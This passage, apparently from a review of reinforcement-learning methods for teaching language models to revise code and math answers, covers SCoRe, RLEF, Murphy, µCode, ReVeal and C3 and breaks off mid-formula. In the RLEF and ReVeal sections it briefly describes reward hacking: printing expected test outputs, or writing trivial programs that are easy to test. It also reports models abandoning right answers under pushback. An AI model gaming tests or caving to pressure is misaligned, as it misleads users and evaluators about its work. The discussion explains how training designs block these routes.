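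Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, found another prerequisite when they trained models on mathematics in Korean. The models reason much better in English. When prompted to correct a flawed solution, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 67.8% of the time in English and 34.7% in Korean. Kim and colleagues trained three models with GRPO, rewarding a correct final answer in the required format but giving no extra reward for revision. They then chose 100 problems per dataset that the model had initially got wrong, showed it the wrong solutions, and counted how often it found and corrected the mistake.

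| Model | GSM8K, RL only | GSM8K, tuned before RL | MATH, RL only | MATH, tuned before RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 60% | 6% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7% | 53% | 10% | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2% | 4% | 29% | 68% |

RL alone led to little correction, except for Qwen3-8B on MATH. For the "tuned" columns, Kim and colleagues first adjusted 100 early-layer neurons important for processing Korean. They conclude that RL can strengthen correction only when the model can already reason in the language. But the tuning data consisted of worked corrections that began in English and ended in Korean, so the models may have learned the habit of correcting directly from these examples. However, fine-tuning Llama on the same data in other ways led to less correction after RL, so the examples alone can't explain the result. Kim and colleagues didn't use SCoRe's two stages, so their result concerns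 ordinary RL.

### Practice at revising and better first answers

Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *ReflexiCoder*, trained Qwen3-8B to write a program, reflect on its bugs and revise it, all within one response and without running any code. The training reward did depend on running the code. It was highest when the final program passed every test, and it also included credit for each revision that improved the test score and a penalty for each one that lowered it. Another term favoured large improvements in few revisions, and a response in the wrong format earned no credit for its code.

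The trained model can answer once or, with a system prompt, go through the full cycle of reflection and revision. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | ReflexiCoder, one answer | ReflexiCoder, with revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 89.0 | 94.5 | 95.7 |
| BigCodeBench | 32.6 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.8 | 52.2 | 54.1 |
| CodeForces | 23.7 | 37.3 | 37.7 |

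Most of the improvement already appears in the single answer. On CodeForces, a set of competition problems, revision accounts for only 0.3 of the 14 points gained. On BigCodeBench, which tests practical programming, it accounts for nearly half of a much smaller gain. Even these figures do not strictly measure gains from correction, because the single-answer and revision modes use different prompts and produce separate first programs.

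With the system prompt, the model revised exactly once on all 164 HumanEval problems and on 1,139 of the 1,140 BigCodeBench problems, whether or not the first program needed it. Jiang and colleagues call this pattern disciplined and conclude that the model has learned a general strategy for improving its own work, but the behaviour looks more like a fixed routine. The mode with revision used fewer tokens in total than the single answer did.

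The reward for revision seems to matter mainly through its effect on first answers. Without the term for improvement between programs, the single-answer score on LiveCodeBench fell from 52.2% to 39.2%, barely above the starting model. RL that rewarded only a passing program also did worse, by an average of 5.2 points on three harder tests. This concentration of gains in first answers resembles the outcome SCoRe was designed to avoid, where a model learns mostly to improve its first attempt, but it is still a good result for a user who only wants working code.

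### Right answers under challenge

Much of SCoRe's improvement on MATH came from keeping right answers after a vague message that there might be an error. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, tested whether SCoRe models also keep right answers when given an actual argument against them. They trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B with both stages of SCoRe, using the same retry message and *α* = 10. They then took first answers from each starting model, had Gemini 3.8 Flash write an argument against every one, and gave each answer and its argument to both the starting model and the SCoRe model.

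The table covers only the cases in which exactly one side was right. "Kept" is how often the model ended on the right answer when its own side was right, and "accepted" is how often it did so when the challenger was right. The last row for each model is Abbasloo and Cheng's own method, Self-Disagreement.

| Model and training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a right challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 30.6 | 97.0 |
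| SCoRe | 26.9 | 98.4 |
| Self-Disagreement | 78.0 | 73.4 |
| Gemma-2 9B, before training | 7.2 | 98.5 |
| SCoRe | 7.9 | 98.1 |
| Self-Disagreement | 63.1 | 75.2 |

The SCoRe models changed their answers when given almost any argument against them, about as readily as the models they started from. SCoRe did improve the average accuracy of their first answers over nine benchmarks, from 53.3% to 55.3% for Qwen and from 27.0% to 32.9% for Gemma.

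The results looked better when each model wrote the argument against its own answer. In that test, Gemma's average accuracy fell by 7.1 points before training and by 1.4 points after SCoRe. But training may also have changed the model's arguments, so the comparison with a fixed challenger is the cleaner test. Abbasloo and Cheng trained for much less time than Kumar and colleagues, and a longer run might have had more effect. They used 250 steps for Qwen and 100 for Gemma, compared with Kumar and colleagues' 3,000 on MATH.

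In Self-Disagreement, the model answers, argues against its answer in a separate context, judges whether the argument's answer is right, and answers again. The reward covers both answers and the judgement. Models trained this way kept far more of their right answers, but rejected about a quarter of the challenges that were right. To check whether this was only stubbornness, Abbasloo and Cheng biased the starting models towards keeping their first answers until these models changed answers as rarely as the Self-Disagreement models did. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the biased Qwen and Gemma models were still 12.4 and 7.5 points less accurate, because they kept the wrong answers too often and gave up the right ones.

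## RLEF: learning from the results of running code

On programming tasks, a model can get more helpful feedback than SCoRe's fixed retry message, because a computer can run each attempt and return the result. In *RLEF* (reinforcement learning with execution feedback), Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models to use these results. The training problems came from CodeContests, a collection of programming competition tasks that require a program to produce the right output within time and memory limits.

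### Public tests and hidden tests

Each rollout has up to three attempts:

1. The model reads the problem and writes a Python program.
2. Test software runs the program on the *public tests*, the sample cases printed in the problem description.
3. If the program fails, the model receives each failed input with the expected and actual outputs. If the program crashed, ran too long or used too much memory, the message reports that instead. It ends with "Give it another try."
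4. The model writes a new program, with the whole exchange so far in its context.
5. The exchange ends when a program passes the public tests or the model has used all three attempts. The last program then has to pass a larger set of *hidden tests* as well, and this result decides the reward.

With only one set of tests, the model could earn the reward without solving the problem, by writing a program that prints the expected output shown in the feedback. Such a program passes the public tests but fails the hidden ones, which use other inputs. Keeping the public set small also reduces the compute needed for each turn.

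The public tests miss many errors. At least half of the problems in the two evaluation sets have only one public test. A program that passes that test but still has a fault goes straight to the hidden tests, and the model gets no chance to repair it.

### The reward, traced through one rollout

The task reward *r* has three possible values:

- +1 at the end of the exchange if the last program passes every test
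- −1 at the end if it fails any test
- −0.2 for a response that contains no valid code

Gehring and colleagues added the small penalty because models in early experiments sometimes wrote invalid code in the turns before the last. They also subtract a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model *π*₀:

*R*ₜ = *r*ₜ − *β* log [ *π*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) / *π*₀(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) ], with *β* = 0.05

For this penalty, RLEF averages the log-probabilities over the tokens of a response instead of summing them. Summing could push the model towards shorter responses.

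RLEF trains the model with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how far one update can change the policy. A second network, the *value function*, learns to predict the total reward still to come. The *advantage* of a response is the actual total from that turn onwards minus the prediction, and PPO makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. The value function makes one prediction per turn, just before the response begins, and every token in the response gets the same advantage. PPO still updates the policy token by token. When Gehring and colleagues had the value function predict at every token instead, the 8B model's test score was 13.7% rather than 16.0%.

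In one rollout from the trained 70B model, the task is to take two whole numbers, *l* and *r*, and find the largest remainder of *a* divided by *b*, where *l* ≤ *b* ≤ *a* ≤ *r*. For 8 and 26 the answer is 12, the remainder when 26 is divided by 14. The model's first program prints half of *r*, which gives 13. After receiving the expected and actual outputs, the model writes a second program that divides *r* by every number from *l* to *r*. This method is correct, but the program runs out of time because one public case needs about a billion divisions. The third program tries only one divisor, either *l* or the first whole number above half of *r*, whichever is larger. It passes both sets of tests.

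The table shows how this rollout would affect training, leaving out the KL penalty. The predictions are invented for the example.

| Attempt | Reward | Total from here on | Predicted total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, wrong output | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| 2, too slow | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3, passes | 1 | 1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

All three programs become more likely, including the two that failed. That seems reasonable for the second, which had the right method, but a useless second attempt followed by a lucky third would receive the same credit. If the second response had contained no valid code, the totals for the first two attempts would each have been 0.8. Later methods divide the reward more finely among the turns.

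### Three programs, with or without feedback

Gehring and colleagues count every turn as a sample, so they compare repair with fresh attempts under the same limit on samples. Their measure, *n*@*k*, is the expected share of problems solved when a model may write *k* programs and submit *n* of them. For 1@3, a model can write its three programs in one exchange with feedback or as three independent attempts, and it submits one program either way. Only the public tests can end an exchange early, and a user could run those too. The score therefore avoids the problem with RISE's checker score, where an answer key stops the exchange at the first right answer. The number of programs is an imperfect measure of compute, since the model has more text to read on later attempts, while exchanges that pass the public tests early use fewer than three programs.

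The table gives 1@3 scores on CodeContests and on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of simpler Python problems that RLEF did not train on. It compares independent attempts with attempts that follow feedback, before and after training.

| Test and Llama 3.1 model | Before RLEF, independent | Before RLEF, feedback | After RLEF, independent | After RLEF, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, 8B | 11.8 | 10.5 | 9.7 | 16.0 |
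| CodeContests, 70B | 26.2 | 27.4 | 30.3 | 40.1 |
| HumanEval+, 8B | 65.3 | 63.9 | 67.5 | 69.5 |
| HumanEval+, 70B | 73.2 | 75.0 | 78.6 | 80.4 |
| MBPP+, 8B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 57.0 | 63.1 |
| MBPP+, 70B | 66.9 | 70.2 | 67.6 | 72.2 |

Before RLEF, feedback helped little or not at all on CodeContests. The 8B model did slightly better with three independent attempts than with feedback, and the 70B model gained only 1.2 points from feedback. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o also did slightly better with independent attempts (25.3%) than with feedback (24.3%). After RLEF, feedback raised the 8B model's score by 6.3 points and the 70B model's by 9.8.

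The main result is that the score with feedback rose from 10.5% to 16.0% for the 8B model and from 27.5% to 40.1% for the 70B model. (The 27.5% comes from a larger sample of rollouts than the 27.4% in the table.) On 165 test problems, these gains are about 9 and 21 problems. AlphaCodium, an earlier system that leads GPT-4 through a fixed series of prompts and tests, had reached 29% with up to 100 responses and five submissions per problem. Gehring and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art results in the 2024 paper, but in the abstract of the version published at the ICML conference in 2025, they claimed "large performance gains" instead.

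The benefit shrinks when the model has more attempts. With 100 programs and ten submissions per problem, RLEF raised the 70B model's score from 50.3% to 54.5%, a gain of 4.2 points compared with 12.6 for three programs. Gehring and colleagues suspect that RL made the model's programs less varied. Before RLEF, the model could already solve many of these problems if it tried often enough. Much of what it learned was to solve them in fewer tries.

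### Why untrained models gained so little

The untrained Llama models changed their programs very little between attempts and often sent back the same one, even though the feedback pointed out an error. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined a similar habit in small models that call software tools. It compared how likely each model was to write a particular failing call before and after that call appeared in the transcript with its error message. All six models became more likely to write it again. When they chose the most probable token at each step, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the text of the call in the context, whatever message followed it.

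Some newer models use feedback much better. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models five attempts at short Python problems and counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed. Either the attempts were independent, or each retry followed a message saying only that the last program had failed. The message raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate by 17 to 26 points, but changed the rates of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash by at most 3.3 points. Exact copies of the failed program made up 48% of Qwen's revisions, 6% of DeepSeek's and none of Sonnet's.

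Yen and colleagues suggest that Sonnet can work out for itself why its code failed. They tested the models as released, so we can't tell from the experiment what training produced the difference. The test sets were also small, with 40 and 45 problems. Across 26 pairs of models and benchmarks, the gain from more independent attempts was a poor guide to the gain from revising with feedback (correlation −0.08).

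*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) likewise found that seven newer models improved with error messages alone, by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP within five attempts. These gains are relative to a single attempt, and additional fresh attempts would also have improved on that baseline. In a separate comparison with fresh sampling, repair became more worthwhile as models became more capable. The same tests supplied the error messages and graded the programs, so the study lacks RLEF's protection against copied outputs. Models repaired about 77% of errors caused by undefined names but only about 45% of cases where the program ran and gave a wrong result.

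### Feedback from a different problem

The model may score better with feedback because it uses the test results to find and fix the fault, or only because it has learned to write a different program after each failure. Three varied programs could easily beat three independent ones, particularly in the 1@3 tests, where Gehring and colleagues sampled at a low temperature, which makes independent attempts similar.

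To separate these explanations, they ran an incorrect program for some other problem on that problem's public tests and showed the trained models the resulting errors instead of their own. The exchange still ended as soon as the model's own program passed its real public tests, so a request to continue still meant that the last program had failed, and only the details were useless. A model that had only learned to vary its programs should have done about as well as with real feedback.

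The trained models repaired far fewer errors when given the wrong feedback. Gehring and colleagues then measured, at different turn limits, *pass@1*, the chance that a single rollout ends in a correct program, and *pass@10*, the chance that at least one of ten rollouts does. Wrong feedback lowered pass@1, and the drop grew as the model had more turns, but it lowered pass@10 only slightly.

This pattern suggests that both explanations are partly right. Without useful details, the model still produced varied programs, and at least one program across ten rollouts was often correct. It needed the real details to reach a correct program reliably within one rollout. Gehring and colleagues attribute much of the overall improvement to better first programs and more varied later ones, with targeted repair adding to both.

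The control is imperfect because errors from another problem can mislead a model as well as leave it uninformed. Some of the fall in pass@1 may come from the misleading errors, and a bare request to try again would have been a cleaner comparison. The closest experiment trained the 8B model with such a request in place of the test results. Its test score was 10.9%, compared with 16.0% for the standard method and 10.5% before training. But this version also made the model write three programs every time, even when an earlier one had passed the public tests, so the missing test results may not account for the whole difference.

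İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, used a stricter control on three untrained code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. He collected 290 cases in which all eight of a model's programs had failed the public tests, then had the model write four more under each of several conditions. The placebo condition replaced the test results with the same number of generic bullet points, in the same layout. A case counted as solved only if a new program also passed hidden tests.

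| What the model received | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| The problem only | 26 |
| The failed program | 8 |
| The failed program and placebo text | 11 |
| The failed program and real test results | 26 |

Seeing the failed program hurt the model's performance, which fits the copying that *Feedback That Backfires* describes. Real test results offset this harm, but did no better than starting afresh. Their advantage over the placebo reversed in a small separate sample, so it may not be stable. RLEF made repair work better than fresh sampling, although with larger models and harder problems.

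### Comparison with other ways of training

Gehring and colleagues tried several alternatives on the same problems. All figures are CodeContests test scores for three attempts with feedback.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 10.5 | 27.5 |
| Example exchanges in the prompt | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| SFT on successful exchanges | 10.0 | 27.2 |
| RL on single attempts | 10.9 | 32.9 |
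| RL on single attempts, with a separate repair model | 12.6 | not tested |
| RLEF | 16.0 | 40.1 |

Putting successful exchanges in the prompt as examples made both models worse. For SFT, the untrained 70B model produced 313,639 successful exchanges, and training used only the last program in each. SFT did not help on the test problems. Learning from a larger model's mistakes might explain the 8B model's result, but not the 70B model's, because the 70B model learned from its own. The selection required only a correct final program, so the data could also include exchanges that succeeded at once, which contain no repairs to learn from.

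RL on single attempts, which gave no practice at revising, improved the 70B model by 5.4 points, compared with 12.6 from RLEF. Gehring and colleagues think that the model already had a weak ability to use feedback, which benefited when its programming improved in general. The 8B model gained only 0.4 points from RL on single attempts, so nearly all of its improvement from RLEF depended on training over several turns.

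The separate repair model was trained on 1.48 million programs that had failed during the 8B model's single-attempt training, each matched with a randomly chosen correct program for the same problem. A random solution may use a completely different method, so this data trains the model to replace a failed program at least as much as to repair it. The pair of models scored 3.4 points below the single model trained with RLEF.

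RLEF required a lot of compute compared with the offline methods. Each run took about 20 hours on 288 GPUs for the 8B model and 2,304 for the 70B model.

### Weaker independent attempts in the 8B model

RLEF lowered the 8B model's score on the CodeContests test set from 11.8% to 9.7% when the model made three independent attempts. This may be because a program that passes on the third attempt receives the same reward as one that passes on the first, so the reward does little to encourage a correct first attempt when feedback will follow. *MusaCoder* (2026), which describes a system for writing programs for graphics processors, makes the same argument about rewarding the last or best turn. Its solution keeps most of the training signal on the first attempt and uses later repairs mainly to discover better programs.

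*ExecCritic* (2026) also gives a larger reward for success before any feedback. It trains agents that repair whole software projects, and it keeps RLEF's separation of tests. The agent sees the results of one selected test but not the test's code, and the final patch is evaluated on the full official test suite. *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (2026) addresses the issue by measuring first attempts and repairs separately as it trains GLM-4.7-Flash on C++ tasks.

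The loss in the 8B model may not be real, however. It amounts to three or four problems, and on CodeContests' 117 validation problems, RLEF instead raised the model's score for independent attempts from 9.4% to 16.2%. Feedback then added only one more point, for a total of 17.2%, compared with more than six points on the test set. The evidence that the 8B model learned to repair its programs, rather than to write better ones, therefore depends heavily on the choice of problems. The 70B model's results are more consistent, with feedback adding 11.7 points on the validation set and 9.8 on the test set.

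### More turns, more tests and easier problems

With real feedback, the trained models' pass@1 kept rising as Gehring and colleagues raised the turn limit above the three used in training. They also compared many short exchanges with fewer long ones, keeping the total number of programs fixed and this time sampling at a high temperature to make the programs more varied. Before RLEF, the 8B model mostly did best with independent attempts. After RLEF, both models did better than with independent attempts when exchanges lasted three, five or ten turns, and five worked best. SCoRe's accuracy, by contrast, had levelled off soon after the second attempt, but its model received no new information at each turn.

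Giving the models more test results did little to improve their scores. Gehring and colleagues checked each program against 20 tests, including hidden ones, and showed the model up to eight failures. On the CodeContests test set, the 8B model's score fell from 16.0% to 14.4%. The 70B model reached 41.2%, a gain of between about 1 and 3 points, because the paper gives its starting score as 38.0% in this comparison and 40.1% in the main results. Even when shown some of the hidden answers, the models failed most of the problems, so the small number of public tests was not the main obstacle.

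On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the feedback has a slightly different format and also lists the tests that passed. RLEF raised both models' scores with feedback on both sets, by 2.0 to 5.6 points. The gap between these scores and those for independent attempts shows how much the models gain from repair. For the 70B model, the gap on HumanEval+ was 1.8 points both before and after training, so all of the improvement came from writing better initial programs. On MBPP+, its gap rose from 3.3 points to 4.6. The ability to repair programs transferred better in the 8B model, whose gap rose from −1.4 points to 2.0 on HumanEval+ and from 2.2 to 6.1 on MBPP+, although about a third of the MBPP+ increase came from a lower score for independent attempts.

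A lay summary of *RLEF* on the ICML website recommends that developers use RL to train models on the domains they will face in use, which is a narrower conclusion than that models learn a general skill of correction. The 70B model had fewer errors left to repair on the easier problems, which may hide some transfer. Both extra benchmarks also consist of short Python tasks with test results as feedback, so they can't show whether practice with failed tests helps a model use other kinds of feedback.

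## Murphy, µCode and ReVeal: which turn deserves the reward

RLEF gives every turn the same final score, so a useless attempt can earn as much credit as a good one. GRPO has the same problem with *credit assignment*, which means deciding how much credit each turn deserves for the result.

Suppose a model has three turns to write a median function. Its first program returns the first element of the unsorted list. Its second response contains the correct diagnosis, that a list of even length has two middle elements, but a bug makes the program crash. Its third program averages the two elements and passes, so the rollout earns a reward of 1. Three other rollouts on the same problem fail and earn 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, 0.25, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, 0.43, so every token of the successful rollout gets an advantage of 1.73. Training then makes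 the useless first program more likely, along with the diagnosis and the repair. If one of the failed rollouts contained the same diagnosis, its tokens there would get an advantage of −0.58.

Over many rollouts, such mistakes tend to cancel out, because a useless first program precedes failures at least as often as successes. But with only a few rollouts per problem, they add a lot of noise to the training signal.

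### Murphy: credit from later retries

Ekbote, Lingam and colleagues (2025), in *MURPHY*, estimate what a failed attempt is worth by sampling several retries from it. Their method extends GRPO to a tree of programs:

1. The model writes a group of programs for a problem. The reward of each is the share of tests it passes.
2. A program that passes every test ends its branch. Each failed program goes back into the prompt with its test results, and the model writes a new group of programs from there.
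3. Once the tree is complete, rewards pass backwards from the retries to the failed programs that led to them.
4. GRPO compares the programs within each group, using the adjusted rewards.

Ekbote and colleagues tried two rules for the third step. MARS gives a failed program the highest reward among itself and its retries. MERS averages its own reward *r* with the mean reward of its retries, discounted by a factor *γ*. With two turns, the adjusted rewards are:

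MARS: max(*r*, best retry)

MERS: (*r* + *γ* · mean of retries) / 2

Here is a small tree with three first programs, two retries for each failure and *γ* = 1. The last three columns give the first programs' advantages.

| First program | Tests passed | Retries | MARS reward | MERS reward | No credit from retries | With MARS | With MERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | none | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1.30 |
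| B | 0.5 | 1.0 and 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.625 | −0.71 | 0.71 | −0.16 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.375 | −0.71 | −1.41 | −1.14 |

B and C passed the same share of tests, but both rules rank B higher because only B led to a solution. MARS also gives B the same reward as A, which was correct the first time, so in this group the model gains nothing from getting the first attempt right. And because MARS takes the best of several retries, a failed program can earn full credit when the model happens to succeed on one retry by starting over.

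With eight programs per group, the tree can grow from 8 programs in the first turn to 64 in the second and 512 in the third, so most of the experiments trained on two turns. Ekbote and colleagues also prune the tree before passing rewards back. Their better variant keeps the groups of retries whose rewards vary most, because GRPO has nothing to compare when every program in a group passes or every one fails. This cut the programs used for updates from 72 to 40 per problem and lowered Qwen3-1.7B's scores on HumanEval and MBPP by less than a point. Pruning doesn't reduce generation, since the model still has to write all 72 programs first.

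Ekbote and colleagues trained three models on 1,000 programming problems to compare Murphy (using MARS) with single-turn GRPO. Both methods sampled 72 programs per problem. At test time, the models could revise their programs after seeing the results of visible tests, and were scored on hidden tests. Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved with one attempt and with up to three.

| Model and training | HumanEval | MBPP | BigCodeBench-Hard |
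|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 74.2 → 80.1 | 43.5 → 53.9 | 7.2 → 18.2 |
| GRPO | 77.4 → 82.1 | 45.9 → 57.2 | 10.6 → 20.5 |
| Murphy | 79.7 → 86.6 | 44.7 → 62.0 | 7.0 → 20.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 90.0 → 93.5 | 52.1 → 70.9 | 17.6 → 36.0 |
| GRPO | 88.6 → 94.7 | 51.7 → 72.9 | 21.0 → 39.6 |
| Murphy | 92.5 → 95.7 | 53.3 → 73.3 | 22.5 → 41.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B, untrained | 37.2 → 46.0 | 19.9 → 29.6 | 1.4 → 3.7 |
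| GRPO | 41.3 → 43.7 | 32.9 → 35.8 | 0.7 → 2.7 |
| Murphy | 45.5 → 52.2 | 29.3 → 39.7 | 1.8 → 3.4 |

Murphy outperformed GRPO in eight of the nine comparisons, by up to 8.5 points. It most clearly improved correction for Qwen3-1.7B on MBPP, where revision added 17.3 points after Murphy, compared with 11.3 after GRPO and 10.5 before training. For OLMo on MBPP, GRPO cut the gain from revision from 9.7 points to 2.9, while Murphy kept it about the same, at 10.3. Murphy's small leads for Qwen3-4B came almost entirely from better first programs.

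The credit rule seems to matter, at least for OLMo. Replacing MARS with MERS on the same tree lowered its HumanEval score after three attempts from 52.2% to 41.9%. That is no better than a version without branching, which follows each first program with one retry and rewards the final turn. For Qwen3-1.7B, the two rules gave similar results.

Ekbote and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B, without further training, on Aider Polyglot, a benchmark of code-editing exercises that allows a second attempt after a failed test. The model trained with Murphy solved 10.9% at first and 21.6% by the second attempt, against 7.6% and 18.7% for the model without Murphy training. The second attempt added 10.7 points with Murphy and 11.1 without it, so Murphy's gain on this new task came from better first programs rather than better repairs.

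### µCode: the case for rewarding each program alone

In *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025) argue that in programming a correct answer is always one response away, so it may not matter which earlier turn deserves credit. They base their method, µCode, on this argument.

Let *R*(*x*, *y*) be 1 if program *y* solves problem *x* and 0 otherwise. Whether *y* is correct depends only on the problem, not on the programs that came before it. An ideal policy could therefore write a correct program from any state *s*, however bad the history. The advantage of writing *y*, compared with the best available choice, is then

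*A*\*(*s*, *y*) = *R*(*x*, *y*) − max over *y*′ of *R*(*x*, *y*′)

This lies between −1 and 0, so a bad program costs at most one turn's reward. Jain and colleagues call such a task *one-step recoverable*. (Their printed definition only requires *A*\* ≤ 1, which every task satisfies. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, give the bound that the argument needs.)

Recoverability limits how much errors can add up when a model imitates an expert. Suppose the model errs on 5% of turns, and a task has ten turns, each worth a reward of up to 1. If an error loses only that turn's reward, the expected loss is at most 0.5. If it also loses the reward from every later turn, the expected loss can reach 0.05 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 2.75. In general, the loss grows in proportion to the number of turns when the model can recover from errors, and to the square of that number when it can't.

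The premise fails on tasks such as WebShop, a simulated online store, where an agent that has bought the wrong shirt can't go back and buy the right one. A programming agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't undo its mistake either. Contest programming avoids this problem because each turn replaces the whole program. Training on immediate reward alone would also teach a WebShop agent to buy too early, because a search earns nothing while buying the first shirt on the page may earn a partial score.

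Even in contest programming, the argument describes an ideal policy, which wouldn't need feedback. A real model may need to see a failed test before it can write the right program, and it may copy its own mistakes. In the median example, µCode gives the diagnosis no credit of its own, although the repair may have depended on it.

µCode trains in rounds:

1. The current model attempts each problem over up to three turns, with results from public tests.
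2. A second model, the *verifier*, learns to score correct programs above incorrect ones, using the same pairwise loss as DPO but with its own scores.
3. For each problem, the program with the highest score becomes the target response for every recorded state, including those that follow failed attempts.
4. The first model trains on these targets with SFT.

At test time, the model can write five programs per turn and continue with the best one, judged by the public tests and then by the verifier. Jain and colleagues trained Llama models on MBPP's 374 training problems and compared µCode with the untrained model and with SFT on its successful exchanges.

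| Model and training | MBPP, one program per turn | HumanEval, one program per turn | MBPP, best of five | HumanEval, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, untrained | 38.9 | 29.3 | 48.5 | 34.3 |
| SFT on successes | 36.7 | 33.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |
| µCode | 37.9 | 35.4 | 50.7 | 41.7 |
| Llama 8B, untrained | 58.9 | 60.4 | 68.1 | 61.2 |
| SFT on successes | 57.7 | 59.8 | 68.6 | 63.2 |
| µCode | 62.3 | 57.9 | 68.8 | 62.2 |

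µCode's results are mixed. With one program per turn, it left the 1B model slightly worse on MBPP and the 8B model 2.5 points worse on HumanEval. Choosing among five programs helped every model, and on MBPP it helped far more than the training did. The verifier is useful mainly where no tests exist. On MBPP, the 1B µCode model scored 37.9% with a random choice at each turn, 45.1% with the verifier alone, 49.8% with public tests alone and 50.7% with both.

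Ekbote and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with Murphy on the same 374 problems and used µCode's test software. Murphy scored 68.9% on HumanEval and 63.7% on MBPP, compared with µCode's published scores of 60.9% and 62.1%. The HumanEval lead is about 13 problems. This comparison doesn't settle whether earlier turns need credit, because Murphy also uses on-policy RL where µCode uses SFT.

COBALT keeps µCode's premise but replaces imitation with RL. Chen and colleagues sample one set of exchanges of up to three turns, cut each exchange off after every turn, and train the model to write only the next program. The reward is the share of hidden tests that this program passes. With up to eight turns, Qwen3-8B rose from 32.3% to 38.5% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems. It gained 8.1 points over the first three revisions, compared with 2.1 and 4.0 in published results for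 two methods that train on whole exchanges. Those methods used different training data, so the comparison is only suggestive, but COBALT's results are good evidence that rewarding single programs can teach revision in contest programming.

Chen and colleagues accept that a model can't recover from every state in one step, for example when it has misunderstood the problem. They kept only exchanges with at least one correct program and checked whether gains depended on how often the starting model reached one. Accuracy rose from 30.1% to 57.4% where it did so in 25–50% of exchanges, but only from 2.1% to 7.9% where it did so in fewer than 25%.

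### ReVeal: rewards for code and for tests

RLEF and µCode both rely on public tests, which many real projects lack. *ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write its own tests. In each turn, the model writes a program and a set of test cases. A Python interpreter runs the program on them, and the results go into the context for the next turn.

The credit scheme adds separate rewards for programs and tests to a reward for the final result:

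- The first program earns the share of hidden tests it passes. Each later program earns the change in that share, which is negative if the revision made things worse.
- Each set of tests earns the share that a reference solution passes, so a test with the wrong expected output lowers the reward. The set also receives the reward of the next program, because good tests should lead to a better revision.
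- The whole exchange earns 5 times the final program's share of passed tests, plus 1 for the right format or minus 1 for the wrong one.

A program gets no credit for the tests written after it. Otherwise the model could write trivial programs that are easy to test. In the following exchange, the final program passes everything, so the shared outcome is 6.

| Response | Own reward | From the next program | Shared outcome | Total |
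|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program, passes 40% | 0.40 | none | 6 | 6.40 |
| First tests, three of four valid | 0.75 | 0.60 | 6 | 7.35 |
| Second program, passes 100% | 0.60 | none | 6 | 6.60 |
| Second tests, all valid | 1.00 | none | 6 | 7.00 |

As in RLEF, a value function's prediction is then subtracted from each total. The useful tests get more credit than the weak first program, but the shared outcome still makes up most of every total. An easy test that reveals no faults still earns the reward for valid tests, and only the reward from the next program favours tests that find faults.

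Jin and colleagues trained DAPO-Qwen-32B, which had already had RL on mathematics, with a limit of three turns. On LiveCodeBench, it solved 34.8% of problems with its first program, 36.7% by the third turn and 38.7% by the 25th. Most of the improvement from revision came within or just after the trained range, but it didn't level off as early as SCoRe's. One reason is that the model gets new test results at each turn. Another is probably that ReVeal keeps only the last three turns in the context, so the model never reads a longer history than it did in training.

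An ablation separates the effect of the turn-by-turn rewards from the effect of the loop. The last two rows show results with up to eight turns at test time.

| Training | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on code | 31.1 | 18.5 |
| RL on single answers | 32.8 | 21.0 |
| ReVeal, final outcome only | 36.1 | 27.4 |
| ReVeal, all rewards | 37.7 | 30.4 |

About two thirds of the improvement over single-answer RL came without separate rewards for individual turns. With the outcome reward alone, revision broke 1.3% of correct programs on LiveCodeBench and 2.4% on CodeContests, but with all the rewards it broke none. The share of valid tests rose from about 50% to nearly 88% over training.

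In a later version of their paper, Ekbote and colleagues compared Murphy with µCode, ReVeal and a multi-turn variant of GRPO that gives every turn the final reward. They report that Murphy led by 4.38 points on medium LiveCodeBench problems and 4.20 on hard ones, with Qwen3-4B and five attempts.

### C3: bad behaviour in successful rollouts

Newer methods try to assign credit in finer detail or with less computation. *VETTA* (2026) trains one small network to predict the value of both whole turns and individual tokens. *TRACE* (2026) scores turns without a separate value network or the extra continuations that Murphy samples. *C3* (Jian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) corrects credit estimates only where a simple rule detects bad behaviour.

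One study examined agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Its rules flag malformed tool calls and searches that repeat an earlier query exactly or almost exactly. In one PPO run that rewarded only the outcome, 29% of the 63,511 tokens in flagged passages had a positive advantage, so training was making those tokens more likely.

C3 reverses that credit. If a flagged token has a positive advantage *Â*, its new advantage is

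*Ã* = −*κ* · *q* · *Â*

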